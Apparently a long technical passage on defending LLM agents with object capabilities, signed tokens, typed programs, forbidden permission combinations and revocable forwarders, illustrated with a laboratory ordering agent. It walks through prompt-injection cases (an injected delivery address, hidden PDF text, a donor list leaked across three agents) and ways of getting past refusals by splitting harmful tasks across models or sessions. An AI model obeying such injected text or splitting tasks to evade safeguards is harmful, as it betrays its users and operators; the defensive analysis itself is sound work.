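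Two Unix commands for copying a file show how a program can work with narrower permissions. The command *cp foo.txt bar.txt* gives the cp program two file names. Because the user might name any file, cp needs the right to open every file the user can open. With *cat < foo.txt > bar.txt*, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes references to them to the cat program. On an ordinary computer, cat still runs with all of the user's authority, but it could make the copy with only the two references. A flaw in cat would then endanger only those two files.

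### How a program gets a reference

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) lists the four ways a program can come to hold a reference to a resource. The program may have held the reference when the system started, or it may have created the resource itself. Its creator may have given it references the creator already held, which Miller calls endowment. Another program may also pass it the reference, but only if that other program already holds references to both the resource and the recipient. A program cannot obtain a reference just by knowing or guessing the resource's name.

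Two groups of programs with no reference between them can therefore never gain one, because no program can pass a reference from one group to the other. If the agent that reads papers has no reference to the purchasing service, and nothing it can reach will pass it one, no sentence in a paper can make it place an order. The laboratory can check this by tracing references, without predicting what the model will do.

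The rules hold only if programs have no other way to reach each other. C++ does not meet this condition because a program can turn a number into a reference to any part of its memory, and Java does not because objects can interact through shared variables. A language model only produces text, so the software around it has to hold the references and decide which of them a tool request may use.

### How this differs from an access list

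Miller and colleagues call it a myth that access lists and object capabilities are equivalent. Textbooks often present them as two ways of storing one table, with a row for each user and a column for each file. An access list stores a column with the file, and a capability list stores a row with the user. Miller and colleagues object that the table does not show how rights change over time or how a program specifies which right it is using.

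With an access list, a program names a file and the system separately looks up whether to allow the request. This separation is how Hardy's compiler came to overwrite the billing records. The list must also name everyone who may use the file, and it is hard to keep up to date when programs start and stop constantly. Administrators therefore list a few stable accounts, and every program a person runs shares that person's rights. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program separately, while capability systems routinely did. A laboratory that starts a new agent for every order would need separate permissions for each agent.

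An access list lets the owner of a file see who has permission to use it, but Miller points out that it doesn't show who has authority to use the file through someone else's program.

### References, tokens and lists of tools

Agent developers use the word "capability" for true object references, but also for signed tokens and plain lists of permitted tools. These mechanisms give different protection.

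A signed token is data that states what its holder may do and carries a signature that nobody can forge. Miller and colleagues compare such tokens to keys, because a holder can usually copy one and give it to anyone, whereas a program can send an object reference only to programs it can already reach. Tokens have the advantage of working between separate computers. Two token formats, *Macaroons* and *Biscuit*, support attenuation, which means that any holder can add conditions that narrow a token but nobody can widen it (*Delegation Without Trust*, 2026). *CAPMAS* (2026) uses Macaroons so that one agent can pass a narrower permission to another without contacting the original issuer. It also notes that the format can't determine which permissions a plain-language request calls for.

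A list of permitted tools is much weaker. If "place an order" is on the list, the agent may order anything and send it anywhere. Mellafe Zuvic found this gap in the popular agent frameworks. POSIX capabilities, an older mechanism, have the same defect. They are a fixed set of switches, one of which lets a program change the owner of any file on the computer. Miller and colleagues argue that such switches cannot provide least privilege on their own because they cannot refer to individual files.

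### A token for one supply order

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed token for each approved tool call. The model proposes a call and declares a purpose for it. A wrapper around the tools passes the proposal to a policy engine, which issues a token if the call satisfies a policy written in advance. A gateway then verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

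Their example policy covers bank transfers. Adapted to the laboratory's supply orders, it might look like this:

```
grant place_order {
  action: write
  resource: "purchasing/orders"
  intent: [restock]
  trust: >= 0.5
  requires: [look_up_item]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  deny_groups: [purchasing_write]
  bound_params: [delivery_address]
}
```

The token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must already hold a token for looking up the item, and "restock" is the only purpose it may declare. The last line protects the delivery address by requiring a check on where the address came from, which Suresh and Gao call argument provenance. This check also requires the laboratory to label its sources. Suppose the laboratory marks the staff's instructions and the address field of its own account record as trusted, and the text of papers as untrusted.

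A researcher now asks the agent to reorder an antibody for delivery to the laboratory's usual address. The agent looks up the item, reads the address in the account record and proposes the order. The policy engine makes seven checks:

1. The agent is not in a sandbox because of earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, here the delivery address, have support from a trusted source.
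4. The policy permits the declared purpose.
5. The agent's trust score, which falls after refusals and other anomalies, is high enough.
6. The agent holds every token that the policy requires first.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds.

If the order passes, the engine signs a token with the following contents (the values are invented, but the fields are AgentCap's).

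| Field | Value for this order |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | T-381 |
| Agent and session | ordering agent, session 12 |
| Action and resource | write, purchasing/orders |
| Declared purpose | restock |
| Trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| Time of issue and expiry | 10:00:00 and 10:00:30 |
| Calls allowed | 1 |
| Tokens required first | look_up_item |
| Groups for forbidden combinations | purchasing_write |
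| Audit record | A-902 |

Before forwarding the order, the gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token hasn't expired, been withdrawn or been used up. It also checks that the agent, action and resource match those named in the token. Unlike an ordinary key, a copied token is therefore useless to a different agent.

Suppose the agent has also read a paper whose supplementary file contains an instruction to send the next order to a storage unit across town. The model follows the injected instruction and proposes the same order with the new address. The first two checks pass because the agent is in good standing and ordering is a permitted tool. The third fails because the engine finds the address only in the text of the paper. The engine issues no token, so the order never reaches the purchasing service. AgentCap records the refusal and returns the reason to the model, which can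 try again with the address from the account record.

The engine made this decision without judging whether the paper was malicious or what the model intended. Requiring the model to declare a purpose would not have helped, because it would presumably have declared "restock" for either address. If the researcher had asked for delivery to the storage unit, that address would have come from a trusted source and the engine would have allowed the order.

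The token does not contain the delivery address, so the gateway's comparison of action and resource would not detect a change made to the address after the engine issued the token. AgentCap relies on its wrapper, which Suresh and Gao treat as trusted, to send the same call that the engine checked. The budget counts calls, not money, and the policy language has no field for a spending limit or a list of approved suppliers. The purchasing service would have to enforce those.

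### What AgentCap did on the benchmarks

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated tasks with injected instructions. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work and combines them with attacks to make 949 test cases. InjecAgent has 1,054 attack cases. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with and without AgentCap, and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

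| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Attack success falls substantially, with a moderate loss of performance on ordinary tasks. In a smaller test, a system that limited only the lifetime of permissions and the number of calls let eight calls through before its call budget ran out, while AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and completed the intended work. Short-lived permissions are evidently not enough if an attacker can use them before they expire. The checks also add almost no delay, since issuing and verifying a token each took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

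Suresh and Gao sort the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o into three kinds. Some aimed only to make the model write particular text, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect. In the laboratory, an injected instruction to order 50 vials instead of two would get through, because the example policy protects only the address. The rest put a malicious value into a protected argument through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted, which in the laboratory might be a free-text note in a supplier's catalogue.

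Unprotected arguments and unlabelled fields are mistakes in the policy, and GPT-5.4 presumably worked under the same policies. Its score of zero is therefore probably due in part to the model's own resistance to attacks that the policy would have allowed. A model that is easier to manipulate might not get the same result.

Each result comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Suresh and Gao also wrote the AgentDojo policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, though they froze the policies before testing and included no rules aimed at particular attacks. A real laboratory has to write its policy before it knows everything its staff will ask for, so it would probably refuse more legitimate requests.

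The attacks also came from fixed benchmarks. An adaptive attacker, who learns how the defence works and adapts the attack to it, might look for unprotected arguments and unlabelled fields. Suresh and Gao leave testing against such an attacker to future work. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small adaptive test on a related system, which derives an agent's permissions only from the user's authenticated request. The search for a working attack failed on all 30 targets outside the user's authority. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a method that worked on 5% of such targets would still fail on all 30 about one time in five. The version they tested could also restore some calls that one of its checks had blocked, so their proofs do not fully cover it.

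### Giving each field one permitted source

AgentCap divides sources into trusted and untrusted, and accepts a protected argument if any trusted source supports it. If the laboratory's account record also contains a collaborator's address in a trusted field, an order sent to the collaborator by mistake would still pass the check.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose a stricter rule in a system called IntentCap. Each part of a permission may come from only one of four sources:

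- The user's request supplies the goal, the objects to work on, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a manual, supply the procedure.
- A tool's description supplies the form of the call and the credentials it may use.
- Results from tools and the contents of files supply observed values.

A tool's description, for example, is legitimate but may not determine a destination. Zheng and colleagues apply the rule to a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report an issue in a named software repository. Text from the PDFs may fill a spreadsheet and perhaps the body of the issue report, but may not determine which repository receives it. If hidden text in a PDF names an attacker's repository, the request fails even if that repository is on a general list of permitted sites. The rule also catches honest mistakes, such as the agent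 misreading a table heading as the repository's name.

A language model proposes each permission, which the paper calls a lease, and an ordinary program decides whether to accept it. For every destination, the program requires a pointer to where the user named it. A lease can narrow but not widen what the user authorised, and it expires after use. Unlike AgentCap's token, a lease also covers the arguments of the call. In the laboratory, an order to the storage unit would fail because the user had not named that address. An order to "the usual address" might also fail, unless the laboratory's interface let the user select the address from a list of choices.

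Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted none that it should have refused. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks on legitimate behaviour. When they treated all four sources as a single trusted source, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. When they merged only two sources at a time, it wrongly accepted between 43% and 50%.

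Most of the protection in this test came from keeping the sources apart. But the test used only events that a correct system should refuse, so the 94% doesn't estimate how often an ordinary agent would go wrong. Replaying recorded events also cannot show whether an attacker could find another way to succeed. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested complete attacks, including attempts to mislead the part of the system that labels sources. When a user pastes a document into a request, for instance, the system has to identify which words are the user's own. As a precaution, the prototype blocks such text from filling any field that grants authority.

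### Permissions in the types of a program

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses true object references instead of tokens. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes a short program in Scala instead of calling tools one at a time. The compiler checks the program's permissions before translating it into runnable form, and the program does not run if any are missing.

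In most programming languages, a value's type shows whether it is a number, text or something else. TACIT uses an experimental Scala feature that makes the type also show which object capabilities the value can use. A function that turns one text into another and writes to a file *f* has the type String ->{*f*} String. A function with the type String -> String uses no object capabilities, so it can't write a file or send a message. The compiler also prevents agents from using Scala features that could hide or forge a permission.

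A wrapper called *Classified* lets an agent work with data it must not reveal. Suppose a laboratory wraps its donors' names. The agent can apply a function to the names only if the function uses no object capabilities, and the result stays wrapped. It could therefore count the donors who gave two samples, but a program that emailed a name would not compile. When the agent prints a wrapped result, the user sees the answer but the agent receives only asterisks. A separate trusted model can summarise wrapped text, and its summary is also wrapped.

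Permissions can also have a limited lifetime. The agent gets access to a directory only within one block of its program, and the compiler rejects code that carries that access out of the block. No gateway has to check for an expired token, because a program that kept the permission too long would not compile.

For the main safety test, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project containing secret keys and documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injection attacks, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. With the secrets wrapped, neither Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed any in 131 trials each. Without the wrapper, Claude revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Most of these leaks followed user requests, and injections succeeded in only 3 of 240 trials. The test is therefore stronger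 evidence that the wrapper stops users from extracting secrets than that it stops injections.

The group also adapted AgentDojo to the system. Across two other models and 1,926 attack trials, the benchmark counted one success, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review recommending the attacker's hotel. Odersky and colleagues say the system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks the origin of data while a program runs. That holds for some combinations of model and task type, but the results varied a lot. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 53% of office tasks compared with CaMeL's 81%, while with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro it completed 64% of travel tasks compared with CaMeL's 1.4%.

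Writing typed programs did not seem to make agents less capable. In simulated airline and retail customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed programs than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software problems, MiniMax did slightly worse with typed programs, solving 41.7% compared with 43.3%. The compiler rejected fewer than 8% of the programs in the customer-service tests, and the agents usually corrected them within one or two attempts.

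*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by letting an agent's code direct the rest of its own work. The agent's permissions are exactly the names available at the point where its code runs. The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole, so an agent cannot reduce an account balance in one line and then fail on the next.

The compiler's type checks don't cover what an outside program does if the agent starts one. They also can't tell the right delivery address from a wrong one, because both are just text. The laboratory could solve the address problem by giving the agent an ordering function with the laboratory's address built in and no address argument. The injected sentence then couldn't change the address. Baig and colleagues used the same principle in their experiment when they removed the customer identifier from a tool. For a laboratory with a single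 address, this is simpler than checking where the address came from. A laboratory that also ships to collaborators would need a separate function for each destination or a check like IntentCap's.

### Who writes the policy, and what a mistake costs

All these systems depend on someone deciding what the agent should be able to do. Surapani and colleagues divide that decision into several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs them, which arguments it may use, how much data a tool returns, and how much authority it may pass to another agent. A limit at one level may not cover another. Restricting the laboratory agent to read-only queries, for example, doesn't keep donors' names out of the answers.

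People who know the task often cannot write the rules for it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed research papers and commercial products and found that users mostly write rules in ordinary language and trust the model to follow them. The most reliable enforcement used specialised languages that only developers or administrators could write. In the laboratory, the manager knows which collaborators may receive shipments, but a programmer would have to add that rule to the policy. The survey also found that 11 of 14 policy layers in commercial products were fixed before the agent ran, and such rules become outdated as the agent gains tools.

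Setting up these permissions need not take enormous effort. TACIT's reusable code is about 1,000 lines, and its descriptions of the airline and retail tools took a few hundred lines each. But someone has to review every new tool, and a single wrong label can undo the protection. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that AgentCap cannot make up for a policy that marks the wrong source as trusted.

Developers might ask a language model to write the rules, but models make mistakes that are hard to notice. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that 62.5% of results were wrong when a model translated policies containing prohibitions in a single attempt. Often the model wrote only a default refusal, which another rule could override, instead of an explicit ban. It also turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. These rules can still be valid code, so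 checking that they compile will not expose the errors.

Rules written by a model can also be too strict. Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which the agent's model writes a policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed only 68% of ordinary tasks, while AgentCap completed 78%. Progent often limited arguments to values the model had predicted from the request, so it blocked legitimate calls that used other values. An attacker may also influence a policy written during the task. Surapani and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a manipulated prompt to request broader permissions than the user intended.

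It is safer to have a model draft the policy before deployment and other software check it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026) translates written instructions and tool descriptions into formal rules, with one step generating the rules and another criticising them. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than hand-coded rules from earlier work. *ActGov* (2026) has a model revise its rules using examples of normal work and failed defences, and deploys them only when a solver can find no case that violates stated requirements. These checks can find a contradiction or an omission, but if the laboratory forgets to require that orders go only to approved addresses, the solver won't check for orders that go elsewhere.

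Sensible rules can easily conflict. In a customer-service policy, AgentCap's own policy checker found that the agent could never delete a customer's record, because the permissions it had to obtain first were incompatible with the deletion permission. The laboratory could make a similar mistake by copying the trust threshold of 0.8 from the banking example. With AgentCap's default settings, an agent's trust score starts at exactly 0.8 and one refusal lowers it to 0.56, so after the order to the storage unit failed, the agent could not submit the corrected order.

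Saltzer and Schroeder preferred permission lists partly because a person wrongly locked out would complain. When an agent is locked out, the refusal goes first to the model, which may try another route or leave the task unfinished without explaining why. The laboratory would have to review the refusal log to learn that its policy was too strict. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents.

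## What happens when restricted parts are combined

Developers usually design and test a restriction for one agent or one model at a time. A restriction is *composable* if the whole system obeys it whenever each part does. Suppose the laboratory runs five ordering agents. If each agent can have goods delivered only to the laboratory, the same is true of the five together, so that restriction is composable. A spending limit of $1,000 a day is not composable, because five agents that each obey it can together spend $5,000. Many limits on permissions and abilities are not composable either.

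### How harmless permissions add up

Suppose the laboratory divides its work among three agents. A reading agent opens papers and can send messages to a records agent. The records agent can look up samples and their donors' names in the database, and can send messages to an ordering agent. The ordering agent can email suppliers but cannot open the database.

A paper now contains a hidden instruction to attach the donor list to the next request for a quote, and an email address to send it to. The reading agent repeats the instruction in its summary, the records agent attaches the list, and the ordering agent sends it. Each agent uses only the permissions it was meant to have. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the ordering agent has no permission to read the donor records, but it has authority to do so through the records agent.

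Miller and Shapiro explain that such authority depends both on how permissions are arranged and on how the programs along the path behave. Someone who knows only the arrangement can be sure that the donor records won't get out if no path leads from them to the outside, but if there is a path, they can conclude only that the records might get out. A programmer can study an ordinary program's code to find out whether it would send them, but nobody can do this reliably for a language model, so a cautious designer should assume that agents will use every available path.

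The designer can, however, put a simple program between the records agent and the ordering agent. Miller and Shapiro describe a *data diode*, a few lines of code that carry only whole numbers, and only in one direction. A similar program could pass on only a valid catalogue number and a small quantity, which would leave little room to encode a donor's name.

A single agent can combine permissions in the same way. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case reported by the security group Snyk Labs, in which an agent had access to two tool servers. One fetched web pages, and the other converted files, including local ones, into text. Instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent read a private file with one server and send it to the attacker through the other. Each call looked valid by itself, and the user had only asked for a summary of the page.

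In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) looked for such paths before a team of agents started work. The team pays a small firm's suppliers and runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls access through object capabilities. Only the email agent can read suppliers' messages, and it has no access to the bank. One agent approves payments and another makes them, so neither can pay anyone alone. But the kernel does not check the content of messages between agents, and text from an email can pass through the invoice agent to the coordinator.

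Alhindi worked out the possible flows between agents from the same specification that the kernel enforces. This exposed unsafe combinations that checking each agent separately had missed, and live runs confirmed them. The method requires the agents and their connections to stay fixed during a run, so it suits an accounts office better than an agent that creates new helpers as it works.

### Why approving each part is not enough

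Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal proof of the general problem. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be two things a system can have, and let *f* be a forbidden result that requires both. Write cl(*A*) for everything a system can reach if it starts with *A*. Then:

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁},  cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂},  cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

An agent with only *u*₁ and an agent with only *u*₂ are each safe alone, but together they can reach *f*. In the laboratory, *u*₁ could be access to donors' names and *u*₂ the ability to email strangers.

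Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about this for decades. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks that used multiple tools and found that 42.6% had steps that depended on several things at once. Most of these dependencies are presumably harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The figure suggests that tests of single tools miss a lot of what agents do, but it doesn't measure how many systems are dangerous.

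Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that a list of approved agents cannot always allow every safe pair and block every unsafe one. For example, two senders, A1 and A2, send the numbers 1 and 2 respectively and then stop. Two receivers, B1 and B2, run a dangerous program only if they receive 1 and 2 respectively. All four are safe alone. A1 is also safe with B2, and A2 with B1, so a list that allows every safe pair must include all four. But that list also allows A1 with B1, which is unsafe. A stricter list could leave out both receivers, but it would also reject harmless pairs such as A1 with B2.

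They also show that separate monitors can fail even if each one perfectly recognises the dangerous program, because two agents can each run a harmless piece of it and neither monitor sees the whole. A monitor that sees every agent's work could in principle put the pieces together, but the agents may belong to different companies.

Franco and Gershenson prove that no general procedure can predict whether an agent with an unlimited computer will run a dangerous program. Setting finite limits makes the question answerable, but in the worst case it remains impractically hard. Their proof is consistent with Alhindi's result, because Alhindi asked only which paths exist, not what the agents would do with them. That question is much easier, and a finding that no path exists is still reliable. However, many of the paths Alhindi's method flags will never cause harm.

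### Passing on less than one holds

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents, which may need permissions to do it. Attenuation keeps the recipient from getting more than the giver has. In AgentCap, the token system from Suresh and Gao, an agent can derive a child token from a parent token only if

*a*′ = *a*,  *r*′ = *r*,  *b*′ ≤ *b*,  *e*′ ≤ *e*,  *d*′ < *d*

where the marked letters belong to the child. The action *a* and resource *r* must stay the same. The number of calls *b* and the expiry time *e* may shrink but not grow. The depth *d*, which is how many more times agents may pass the token on, must fall at each step, so every chain of delegation eventually ends.

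For example, a coordinating agent with a token for three orders before 10:05 could give the ordering agent a token for one order before 10:01, but not a token for reading donor records. When the ordering agent uses its token, the gateway checks every signature back to the original token and confirms that nobody has withdrawn any token in the chain. The policy also specifies which types of agent may delegate to which. In Suresh and Gao's tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or use it in an unrelated session.

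These conditions compare each child token with its parent, so by themselves they do not limit the total given to several children. A parent token that allows three orders could have three children that each allow three. The gateway would need to keep a shared count of orders to prevent all nine.

Attenuation also would not have protected the donor list, because the agents in that example passed on text rather than tokens, and each used its own permissions to act on it. AgentCap ensures that a message carries no authority, so a request to place an order is useless unless the recipient has its own token. But the ordering agent was allowed to send email.

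### Forbidden combinations

A policy can also forbid combinations of permissions that would be dangerous together. The usual example is access to private data and a way to send it out. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), Noyan describes a company policy under which an agent that can read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. If a task seems to need both, the software removes the outbound permission. Noyan has released 600 invented workplace requests for testing such policies, but has not shown that the design works in practice.

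AgentCap's policy checker checks for dangerous pairs of permissions before deployment. Suresh and Gao's customer-service policy has eight permissions, which make 28 pairs. The checker found that the policy prohibited six of them and that no agent could have both access to sensitive data and an external channel. A banking policy with 11 permissions had 55 pairs, nine of them prohibited. The checker is useful because such policies would be tedious to review by hand, though it too depends on correct labels.

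Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule that a developer can apply without special software. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. A spam message tells the assistant to collect private emails and forward them to an attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties, so the developer can stop it by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by keeping private data away from it, or by requiring a person to approve messages to new recipients. An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties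 to another during a session, for example by browsing the web and then permanently losing the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files.

The rule is easy to remember and covers the most damaging attacks, but Meta warns that it does not stop an agent from making mistakes or a user from approving a warning without reading it. It also applies to one agent at a time. The laboratory's reading agent handles untrusted papers, its records agent has private data, and its ordering agent communicates externally. If the laboratory counts only each agent's direct permissions, each one complies, even though the team as a whole has all three properties.

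AgentCap cannot express the Rule of Two directly, because its compiler turns a ban on three things together into a ban on every pair. An agent would then be limited to one of the three properties, which is stricter than Meta intended. A system by Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, can prohibit longer sequences of actions. It represents what an agent may do as a set of resources *R*, actions *A*, types of data *D* and forbidden combinations *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the recipient's scope is

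(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

where 1 marks the giver's scope and 2 the limits of the recipient's role. The recipient gets only the resources, actions and data that appear on both lists, but it inherits the prohibitions from both. No agent further down the chain can remove one.

Muruaga checks each request against current permissions and against what has already happened in the session, because private data stays in a model's input after the permission to read it has expired. If a policy only stopped an agent from holding read and email permissions at the same time, the agent could read a donor list, wait for the read permission to expire, and then ask for permission to send email.

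To test the system without relying on the model's good behaviour, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one. The protection blocked every attempt to steal data, whereas between 75% and 100% succeeded without it, depending on which of AgentDojo's four areas the task came from. However, it also reduced the share of tasks agents completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. The guarantee holds only if the list of dangerous combinations is complete and the system decides on requests one at a time, so that two halves of a combination can't get through together. It doesn't cover attackers who can work across sessions.

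Another approach attaches the restriction to the data. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* describes a design in which a file written by an agent that has read private data gets a "sensitive" label, as does any agent that later reads the file. The software then blocks that agent from using the network unless an authorised process has removed the private material. If it covered messages as well as files, this design would have stopped the ordering agent from emailing the donor list. Its likely drawback is that labels spread, so after a busy day many agents might be unable to contact anyone, even about harmless matters.

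### Switching on several modules

Combining abilities in a model's weights raises the separate questions of whether the parts still work together and whether they produce an ability nobody meant to allow.

GRAM's core is always on, so if *N* counts the core and the removable modules, there are 2^(*N*−1) possible profiles. With four modules, *N* is 5, and 11 of the 16 profiles have two or more modules on.

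Roland and colleagues tested a model with only its virology module on and with all four modules on. It predicted virology text about equally well both ways. This surprised them because the model had never trained with all four on, and they do not have a clear explanation for it.

Low-rank adapters did worse. With several adapters on, the model uses the sum

*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + *B*₃*A*₃ + *B*₄*A*₄

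although each adapter learned its subject with only *W* beside it. When all four were on, performance fell on every category of text the researchers measured. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) attributes such problems partly to the lack of any restriction on the directions in which each adapter changes the model's output. Separately trained adapters can therefore interfere with each other.

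Careful merging can avoid a loss of performance. *LatentSkill* (2026) combined adapters for two kinds of simulated household task and included their shared components only once. The merged model completed 25 of 31 tasks of one kind, including all 21 that the adapter trained on that kind alone had completed. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

These results concern whether combined modules remain useful and do not show whether a profile is safe. Roland and colleagues measured loss one subject at a time, and found that a model with its virology and cybersecurity modules on can predict papers in both fields. They did not test tasks that need both fields, such as working out how an intruder could alter the settings of a vaccine plant. Few papers in either field discuss this, so a model could gain the skill with hardly any change in its average loss on either subject.

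Some evidence suggests that joint skills can arise this way. In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) trained adapters on separate skills and merged them for tasks that needed both. On mathematical word problems, their method did 43% better on average than earlier ways of merging models and 12% better than methods that merged the training data. They chose the weighting of the adapters to combine useful skills, so GRAM's modules might not combine as well.

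A developer should therefore test profiles as well as individual modules. This is feasible with four subjects, but ten subjects would give 1,024 profiles, 1,013 of them with at least two modules on. The developer could instead forbid certain modules from being enabled together. This would be easy to enforce within one deployment because the developer controls the switches, but a person with access to two deployments could still take an answer from one and give it to the other.

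### Getting a removed ability from somewhere else

An agent can also regain a missing ability through its tools. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about biology papers when the prompt included the abstract, and an agent with a search tool may be able to find the abstract on its own. Another model can help more than a document can, because it can answer follow-up questions.

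*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) was an early demonstration that combining models can make misuse easier. The researchers paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that was willing to help but often not good enough. In one version, the weak model wrote harmless questions related to the harmful task, the strong model answered them, and the weak model used the answers to finish the task. The pair succeeded much more often than either model alone, even though the strong model's refusal training worked as intended and it never gave a harmful answer.

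Later experiments by Kothamasu and colleagues, which Franco and Gershenson summarise, split harmful tasks into parts that looked harmless and gave each part to a separate session. Models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the complete tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. These rates show that a safeguard checking one conversation at a time misses most of the parts, but they don't show whether the answers were useful when combined.

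Removing an ability from the strong model would help more than refusal training if the parts of a harmful task sent to that model required the ability. A model that knows no virology can't answer a virology question, even one that looks harmless. But many parts may need only ordinary chemistry or programming, which the developer wants to keep. Jones and colleagues did not test models with a subject removed from their weights, so it is unclear how much outside help such a model would need.

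Franco and Gershenson point out that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, but that once it can store results and run programs, it can in principle carry out any computation a computer can. Tests of the model alone therefore cannot establish the limits of an agent built from it. An agent that can install specialist software, for example, may well be able to do things its model can't. The result is theoretical, though, and does not mean that a weak model with a computer can solve any problem in practice.

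Removing an ability from a model limits only that model, and the system's abilities also depend on what the model can call. If a laboratory's agent uses a model without virology knowledge but can consult an unfiltered model, the agent has access to that knowledge again, and the laboratory should count the connection as one of the agent's abilities. An enforcement layer could restrict the agent to approved papers and to other models with virology knowledge removed. It could not stop a staff member from opening an unfiltered model on a personal phone and pasting its answer into the agent's next prompt.

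## Taking back a permission or an ability

Sometimes an owner has to withdraw a permission or an ability because a project has ended, an agent has misbehaved, or a model turns out to contain more knowledge than its developer thought. Suppose the laboratory learns that its ordering agent has followed an injected instruction, and wants to stop it from ordering. The laboratory needs to know how soon the orders will stop, whether its other agents can keep working, whether the withdrawal also applies to anyone the agent passed its access to, and what the withdrawal cannot undo.

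### A forwarder that the owner can disable

In an object-capability system, whoever holds a reference keeps it, and not even the creator of the resource can take it away. Miller and Shapiro explain how an owner can withdraw access anyway, using the *caretaker* pattern that Redell described in 1974. Instead of giving the agent a reference to the purchasing service, the laboratory creates two small programs:

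```
make_caretaker(target):
    forwarder: on any request, pass it to target and return the reply
    revoker:   on revoke(), set target to nothing
    return forwarder, revoker
```

The laboratory gives the forwarder to the agent and keeps the revoker. The two programs share the variable *target*, which at first refers to the purchasing service, so the agent can place orders as if it were using the service directly. Once the laboratory calls revoke(), the forwarder has nowhere to send requests and the next order fails.

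If the agent has passed its access to a helper, disabling the forwarder cuts off both at the same moment, because the helper holds only the forwarder. This works even if the laboratory never knew about the helper. The laboratory can also make a separate forwarder for each agent and disable just one.

The pattern fails if the purchasing service gives its clients a direct reference to itself, perhaps to track a delivery, because the agent could keep using that reference after its access through the forwarder is revoked. To prevent this, the forwarder would have to wrap the service's replies too. Caretakers also complicate audits. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised resource. The list would include the forwarder but not the agent behind it, which has authority over the service but no permission to use it directly.

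### The irrevocability myth

Object capabilities can be revoked, though researchers kept writing that they cannot long after Redell's work. Miller and colleagues call this claim the *irrevocability myth* and quote Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who wrote in 2001 that with unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". The myth is based on the facts that nobody can take a reference from its holder and that the holder needs nothing else to use the resource. But the owner decides what the reference leads to, so after revocation the agent still has its forwarder but can no longer use it to reach the resource.

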